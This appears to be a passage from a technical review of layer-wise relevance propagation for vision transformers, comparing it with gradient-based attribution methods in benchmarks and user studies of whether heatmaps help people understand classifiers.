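Aⱼᵢ = exp(Zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Zⱼₖ)

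Oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ · Vᵢ

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in each token within a similar range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the image, unlike in batch normalization.

Layer normalization breaks conservation because its output stays the same when all its inputs grow in proportion. For example, it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). The sum of gradient times input measures how fast the output changes under this kind of scaling, so for layer normalization the sum is zero. The inputs' relevance therefore adds up to zero no matter how high the class score is.

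Softmax breaks conservation in another way. It maps the inputs (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the outputs are positive even though neither input contributed anything. A rule that distributes relevance in proportion to contribution therefore cannot assign the outputs' relevance to either input.

### LRP rules for attention

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalization as the main reasons simple gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its remedy, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, and the basic LRP rule conserves relevance. But all the relevance goes to the values, so the heatmap leaves out why the network attended to one patch more than another.

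Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. Samek is one of the authors. The difficulty is that each term of an attention output is a product of two activations, a weight and a value. For 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, which adds up to twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / (2·Oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ

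R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / (2·Oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ

The index p numbers the entries in each value list, and the formulas leave out the small stabilizer. Suppose a token attends to two patches with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, AttnLRP gives 1.5 each to the first weight and its value, and 1 each to the second weight and its value. CP-LRP gives 3 and 2 to the values and nothing to the weights.

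For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σₖ R′ₖ)

Here, xᵢ are the softmax inputs, sᵢ are the outputs, and R′ᵢ are the relevances of the outputs. With inputs (2, 1), the outputs are about (0.73, 0.27). If the outputs have relevances (1, 0), the inputs get about 0.54 and −0.27, which add up to 0.27 instead of 1. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.73 to a hidden bias, because softmax gives a positive output even when its inputs are zero. Total relevance is therefore conserved only if the bias's share is included.

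AttnLRP passes relevance through layer normalization unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues found heatmaps much noisier for vision transformers than for language models, so they use the gamma rule in the linear layers of vision transformers.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new network designs. Its software works on the graph of elementary operations that a deep learning library records during the forward pass, so it does not need a separate implementation for each one.

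### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

The scores that the product rule assigns depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where f = 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). The function and its gradients are the same either way. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so all three inputs have the same leave-one-out score.

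You et al. then compared attribution scores with leave-one-out effects in BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews from two collections, SST and IMDB. They removed one word or word fragment at a time and correlated the changes in output with the scores. They also ran deletion tests in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first. The deletion columns in the table show the first result minus the second, so higher is better.

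| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's low correlation with leave-one-out on SST partly to its softmax rule, because CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, agrees better with leave-one-out. But both LRP versions did better in the deletion tests than the leave-one-out scores did, by a wide margin on IMDB. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, and removing one word then changes the output little even if the network uses that word. So disagreement with leave-one-out doesn't prove that LRP is unfaithful.

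Both LRP versions clearly outperformed integrated gradients on text. The only test on images used a small handwritten-digit network without softmax. In that test, AttnLRP's heatmaps for two equivalent ways of ordering the multiplications had a correlation of 0.79, and neither version agreed with the leave-one-out effects. This network is too different from a photograph classifier to show how LRP would do on one.

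### Relevance for position

Attention alone treats patches as an unordered set, so a vision transformer needs extra information about where each patch was. Many models add a learned list of numbers for each position to the patch's token. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave no relevance to this positional encoding. If the patch contributes E and the position contributes P to an input z = E + P, their rule gives the position

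R(P) = P / (E + P) · R(z)

If the patch contributes E = 3 and the position contributes P = 1, a relevance of 8 is split into 6 for the patch and 2 for the position. Earlier methods would drop the 2. Bakish and colleagues measured the position's share of the total relevance in three models from DeiT, a family of vision transformers. It was 17% in the smallest model, 22% in the middle one and 9% in the largest. For networks that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, they use AttnLRP's product rule to assign relevance to the rotation in every layer.

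The method was tested on ImageNet by masking 10% to 90% of each image and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives the results for the predicted class.

| DeiT model | Least relevant first, AttnLRP | Least relevant first, with position | Most relevant first, AttnLRP | Most relevant first, with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
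| Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Higher is better in the columns for least relevant first, and lower is better in the others. Adding position improved the result for every model when the least relevant parts were removed first, by an average of 4.0 points. When the most relevant parts were removed first, adding position worsened the result for the smallest model. It also worsened the result for the largest model when Bakish and colleagues repeated the test for the correct class instead of the predicted one.

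The deletion test checks positional relevance indirectly, because blanking a patch's pixels removes its content but leaves its positional encoding in place. The final heatmap also keeps only positive relevance, so it does not add up to the class score, even though missing relevance was the reason for the new rule. The vision experiments compare only versions of LRP, so they show how to improve LRP but not whether it beats gradient-based methods.

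### Deletion tests against gradient-based rivals

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared an LRP baseline with two methods that combine attention weights and gradients. AGCAM multiplies attention weights by class-specific gradients. Their own method, BiCAM, does something similar in the last two-thirds of the layers but keeps the signs, so its heatmap can also show evidence against a class. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, does not use gradients. For ViT-B/16, Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one by one, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The last column is the difference between the areas under the two curves, as in Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain.

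| Method, ImageNet | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP baseline | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

The methods ranked in the same order on PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs containing two classes. But the LRP baseline is a 2021 hybrid rather than AttnLRP. It weights attention maps by both relevance and gradients, and Achtibat and colleagues say its scores no longer match LRP's original definition of relevance. The result is therefore evidence against this older hybrid rather than LRP as its developers now use it.

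BiCAM is itself close to LRP in how it treats each layer. It multiplies a patch's attention weight by the patch's value and by the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention output. Apart from a step that evens out the attention weights, this divides the output among the patches as CP-LRP would, with the attention weights held constant. The main differences are that BiCAM uses ordinary gradients above that layer and adds up the results from several layers.

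Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, provide the strongest answer from the gradient side. They trace the weakness of gradients on transformers to the same operations that break LRP's conservation. LibraGrad leaves the network's forward computation alone and changes only the backward pass:

- In attention, the gradient flows only through the values.
- In layer normalization, the divisor counts as a constant.
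- In GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input by a gate, the gate counts as a constant.
- Where two branches of the network multiply each other, each branch gets half the gradient.

CP-LRP also makes the first two changes, and the last resembles AttnLRP's product rule. With LibraGrad's corrections, gradient times input is almost a form of LRP's basic rule. Comparing LRP with LibraGrad therefore mainly means comparing two ways of using similar backward signals.

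Mehri and colleagues ran deletion tests on ViT-B with 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They hid the most relevant parts of each image first and measured how far accuracy fell, so a higher score is better. FullGrad+ computes gradient times input in every layer, not just for the image, and sums the results and the contributions of the biases. GradCAM+ and XGradCAM+ are variants of Grad-CAM that also combine layers.

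| Method, ImageNet | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| GradCAM+ | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| XGradCAM+ | 38.6 | 63.9 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |

A random order scored 26.5, CP-LRP 33.3, integrated gradients 35.4 and AttnLRP 38.5. AttnLRP and the corrected gradient times input scored almost the same on ImageNet, but AttnLRP averaged 40.6 over the four datasets, against 38.1 for the corrected gradient times input. FullGrad+ with LibraGrad averaged 62.8.

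The large gap comes from both combining layers and correcting the gradient. FullGrad+ beat AttnLRP even with ordinary gradients, while correcting the gradient without combining layers only matched AttnLRP. Summing AttnLRP's relevance over the layers might remove much of the gap, but the comparison didn't test this. Raw attention weights, which don't depend on the class being explained, scored 44.6 and also beat AttnLRP. This is another sign that a heatmap can do well in a deletion test just by marking the main object.

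These results also conflict with those of Achtibat and colleagues, who report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on vision transformers. AttnLRP also had a better deletion score than SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16 in the 2026 game-theoretic benchmark. Each new method did best in its own developers' experiments.

### HiLRP and newer transformer designs

AttnLRP's rules cover the original design, in which every token attends to every other. Newer networks change the attention step to save computing time. Swin limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values, and MaxViT combines attention within blocks with attention across a sparse grid. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a simpler linear formula.

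Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, sort the operations in these networks into four types, each with its own rule:

1. Linear maps use the gamma rule.
2. For a product of two activations, one factor counts as a constant, as in CP-LRP.
3. For normalization and gates, the divisor or gate counts as a constant.
4. Operations that only rearrange values, such as cutting the grid into windows, pass each value's relevance back to where it came from.

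If every step conserves relevance, the whole chain does too, and a network built from these four types needs no new derivation. Choosing CP-LRP over AttnLRP's softmax rule was a trade-off. In the researchers' tests, CP-LRP retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's rule, but AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B.

The table shows accuracy in the pointing game and the total relevance of the pixels as a share of the class score, where 1 is exact conservation. For the AttnLRP columns, the researchers used ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule.

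| Network | AttnLRP, total | HiLRP, total | AttnLRP, pointing | HiLRP, pointing | SmoothGrad, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

AttnLRP's heatmaps located objects well even when their totals were zero, so a good localization score does not show that a heatmap's values add up to the class score. HiLRP avoids totals of zero but is still far from exact conservation. On EfficientViT-B1, its pixel values add up to only 13% of the class score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the convolutions and in the layer that turns patches into tokens.

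HiLRP's main results include a comparison with Shapley values but no deletion test. The researchers estimated the Shapley values by sampling for segments of 50 images. On a small Swin network, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.31 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for sensitivity analysis and 0.19 for integrated gradients. On PVT-v2, it was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.28 for the best of the other three methods. The gap was smaller on EfficientViT-B2, at 0.42 against 0.32, with an uncertainty of about 0.06 on each figure.

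This is the clearest evidence for LRP over gradient-based methods on the newer designs, though HiLRP's developers produced it from a small sample. It doesn't extend to the original design, ViT-B, where HiLRP scored 0.70 in the pointing game and SmoothGrad scored 0.85. The pointing game was also easy on these photographs, because most of the objects are large and central. On two other localization measures, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scored higher than every real method.

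### Thirteen methods on eight networks

A month earlier, a team with the same lead author had published a broader benchmark (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested whether method rankings from convolutional networks also hold on transformers. Some disagreement was to be expected, since rankings already vary among convolutional networks. The team ran 13 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT (which mixes convolutions and attention) and two sizes of EfficientViT, using photographs from ImageNet-S.

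The table gives pointing-game accuracy for four of the eight networks. The target is the object's bounding box, which a random pixel hits about 60% of the time. LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the effects on the classifier's output.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
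| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
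| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Grad-CAM was at the top on ResNet-50 but scored below a random pixel on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to linear attention, which spreads information across the whole grid, so that Grad-CAM's peak no longer falls on the object.

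They also measured attribution localization, using each object's exact outline instead of its box. No method scored above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, so the pointing game's use of boxes, which cover more than the object, accounts for much of Grad-CAM's lead there. They applied this measure only to gradient-based methods, including the two Grad-CAM versions, and not to AttnLRP.

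Robustness also depended on the network. On the benchmark's robustness measure, where lower is better, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few images with extreme changes dominated its ViT-B/16 average. VarGrad scored 0.61 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin-B.

The main faithfulness measure showed no consistent differences between the methods (p = 0.57). For each image, the software changed 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlated the sets' total heatmap scores with the resulting changes in output. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all the methods and networks. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion that the methods did not consistently differ to the settings they used.

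Those settings were very unlikely to produce a clear result. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so changing it barely affects the output. The researchers also took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, which makes evidence against the class indistinguishable from evidence for it. A correlation computed from only 20 sets varies by about 0.23 by chance, which matches the spread they observed between images.

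The sample size is uncertain as well. The benchmark reports 1,000 images per network and the HiLRP paper reports 100 for its own grid of results, but their pointing-game scores are identical for 11 of the 13 methods on every network they have in common. With 100 images, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

AttnLRP was tested on only one of the eight networks, ViT-B/16, because its published rules did not fit the others. Standard LRP software could not run on the transformers. The remaining measures compare AttnLRP with the gradient-based methods on ViT-B/16. One of them, the faithfulness estimate, hides 448 pixels at a time and checks whether the changes in the network's output match the heatmap.

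| Method, ViT-B/16 | Change under slight noise (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | −0.009 | −0.025 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2.69 | −0.027 | −0.050 |
| Gradient times input | 3.29 | −0.019 | −0.083 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | −0.004 | −0.034 |

AttnLRP was more stable and located objects better than the three methods that do not average over noisy images. SmoothGrad did slightly better than AttnLRP on both measures. All five methods scored close to zero on the two faithfulness measures. The benchmark is good evidence against assuming that a ranking from ResNet-50 holds for a transformer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether LRP or a gradient-based method gives the more faithful heatmap.

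## Whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier

A heatmap can be faithful and still leave a person unable to predict what the classifier will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* gives the extreme example of a complete list of a network's weights, which is perfectly faithful but far too complicated for anyone to use. A heatmap is easier to read because it leaves out most of this information, including some that a person may need. It shows where the evidence is without identifying it. If it highlights a dog's ears, the network may be responding to their shape, colour or fur texture. A heatmap also can't highlight a feature that is missing from the picture, or a property of the whole picture, such as contrast.

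User studies measure understanding by asking participants to predict the classifier's answers for new images, judge whether an answer is wrong, or recognise a picture from its highest-scoring parts. Predicting the answers comes closest to understanding the classifier. Recognition is a weaker measure, because a person can recognise a picture without learning anything about the classifier.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

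Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested LRP heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 on a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs. Each participant saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would find a particular object, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. To help with each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the new photograph.

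Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The heatmaps accounted for about 6% of the variation in participants' scores (η² = 0.063). Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect.

Even the better group did poorly. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. With and without heatmaps combined, they predicted 79.4% of its correct answers but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The heatmaps for missed animals showed very little because there is nothing to mark when the network finds no evidence.

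The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features listed were ones a heatmap could mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. Participants without heatmaps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from such general properties even when the network relies on them. The rule used to make the heatmaps may also have limited their benefit. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, this setting of the alpha-beta rule gave nearly the same heatmap for different classes.

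*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 participants recruited online. It includes sensitivity analysis and gradient times input but not LRP. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. There were three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background
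- telling apart the leaves of two plant families with similar shapes
- telling kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet photographs that the classifier often got wrong

The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no heatmaps, averaged over the sessions. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The control is a map that shows the visually striking parts of each picture and doesn't depend on the classifier.

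| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a significant benefit on the huskies and wolves, as did sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes, probably because the two species look alike in the highlighted regions, so knowing which regions the classifier used did not show which features in them mattered. Across the tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

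Sensitivity analysis tied for last among the real methods on one task and for first on another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that sensitivity analysis heatmaps become very noisy when a classifier relies on the background, but stay readable when it relies on fine details such as leaf veins. Grad-CAM and occlusion are too coarse to pick out those details. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, but it fits how the methods work.

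Gradient times input matches LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, and it was no more useful than sensitivity analysis on any task. Basic LRP would therefore probably not help people more than sensitivity analysis, though a composite might. The LRP result from Alqaraawi and colleagues, which corresponds to a ratio of 60.7/55.1 = 1.10, can't settle this because it comes from a different network, different pictures and a different task.

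### Spotting a shortcut or a wrong label

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues asked people to detect a known shortcut. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants looked at explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the network's answer. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 people, recruited online and with no particular knowledge of AI.

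The methods were LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), Grad-CAM and the researchers' own concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP is meant to show what the network detected as well as where. It splits an LRP heatmap into separate maps for groups of neurons and adds example images that show what each group responds to.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Average |
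|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Grad-CAM came second and integrated gradients last, so LRP's average was between 52 and 64%. An ordinary LRP heatmap was therefore a poor guide even to an obvious shortcut, but adding example images helped a great deal. The researchers included several of LRP's developers and were testing their own new method, but they had no obvious reason to make ordinary LRP look bad.

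Participants also rated how clear the explanations were and how confident they felt. Integrated gradients and LRP got the highest ratings for clarity, and CRP the lowest. The integrated gradients group was the most confident, at about 77%, although its accuracy was close to chance. Clarity ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people have learned from a heatmap.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 2021) studied whether heatmaps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. About 320 participants without special training saw a photograph, the label given by a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Instead of a heatmap, another group saw three similar training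 photographs of the predicted class. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues had dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP because those methods' heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap scored 2 to 4 points higher. But one of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the decision.

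Heatmaps did not help on Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. The confidence threshold alone gave the right decision 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. People shown the three training photographs were right 82.9% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues note that a heatmap often marked a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature identified the breed, much like the fox heatmaps.

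Heatmaps can also make people too trusting. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased people's trust even when the classifier was wrong, and people could not use them to tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

### Recognising a picture from its highlighted parts

One of these studies, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), does compare LRP directly with the plain gradient. Its 62 participants saw photographs of happy and angry faces with only some of the pixels visible. These were the pixels that the plain gradient, LRP or guided backpropagation had scored highest for a network that recognises emotions. Each face appeared in ten steps, from 5% to 60% of its pixels, and at each step participants answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know".

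In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), people recognised the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation, slightly less accurately with LRP, and least accurately with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible, and disappeared above 45%. Response times rose slightly at around 15% and then fell, which Biessmann and Refiano interpret as a sign of mental effort.

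This is weak evidence that LRP explains the network better. Guided backpropagation did best, although its heatmaps hardly depend on the network's top layers. Its crisp outlines make a face easy to recognise whatever the network does. The network was also poor, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.59. When it was wrong, people tended to agree with it more if they saw the guided backpropagation pixels. The test also used only ten faces, and everyone saw each face with all three methods, so participants could have remembered the answer from an earlier round. Neither version of the paper states whether the gradient kept its sign, so the gradient method may not have been exactly sensitivity analysis.

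*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task with 102 ImageNet photographs from 17 classes. It compared three methods, none of them gradient-based: a composite version of LRP, occlusion, and ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. The human baseline was ClickMe maps, which record the parts of a picture that players of an online game marked as useful for recognising it.

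Seventy-six people registered for the experiment and completed 3,836 rounds. In each round, more of the picture appeared every four seconds for up to a minute, and participants typed the name of the object as soon as they recognised it.

| Map | Pictures recognised | Average pixels revealed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 | 1.55 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 | 1.49 |
| ClickMe (human) | 81% | 3,007 | 1.63 |
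| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 1.49 |

Dawoud and colleagues did not measure response times separately. Most people recognised the object between the fourth and ninth of the 15 steps, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds into the round. ProtoPNet's higher recognition rate is hard to compare with the other methods' rates because its maps could reveal more of the picture. LRP had a higher recognition rate than occlusion, but occlusion needed the fewest pixels on 50 pictures and LRP on 35.

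People did about as well with the human maps as with LRP, even though those maps contain no information about the network, so this task reveals little about a classifier. A faithful heatmap would score badly here, as in a localization test, if the network relied on the background. The result does show that LRP's top pixels usually include recognisable parts of the object, which is evidence that its heatmaps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

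### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly tested recognition or preference. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named objects from masked pictures and then chose the clearest heatmap. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM, by how helpful they seemed. Participants said they preferred clear, crisp maps, the same quality that misled people in the border experiment.

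In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient heatmaps for trust and for whether they gave enough information. The study varied how the network was trained but not the attribution method. *See What I Mean?* (2025) varied the colours of LRP heatmaps. Colour matters because a heatmap can explain something only if viewers notice the marked region and know what red and blue mean.

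None of these newer studies compares LRP with a gradient-based method, so the experiment with faces is the only direct comparison of LRP and the plain gradient with human participants. That experiment measured recognition. No study has tested whether LRP helps people predict a classifier's answers better than sensitivity analysis does. Such a test would require a study like the one with huskies, leaves and foxes, with an LRP composite added.

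### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

The available evidence suggests that automatic scores don't predict how much a heatmap helps people, so LRP's results in deletion and localization tests can't stand in for the missing user studies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* compared each method's deletion score with its usefulness on the three tasks and found a weak relationship that may even have been negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people. Six methods per task are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a strong positive one should have been visible.

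Biessmann and Refiano ran their network on the same partly hidden faces that people had seen. Its accuracy did not rank the three methods consistently, and the plain gradient, which had worked worst for people, sometimes came first. The network was unreliable even on complete faces, so this result is better evidence about that network than about automatic tests in general.

Nguyen and colleagues correlated three localization scores, including the pointing game, with how often people made the right decision about each picture. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, because they could also see the photograph.

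These correlations compare pictures within one method, so they don't show whether methods with higher average localization scores are more useful. They also cover only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, where the right decision was always to accept the label, so they don't show whether a heatmap helps people notice mistakes.
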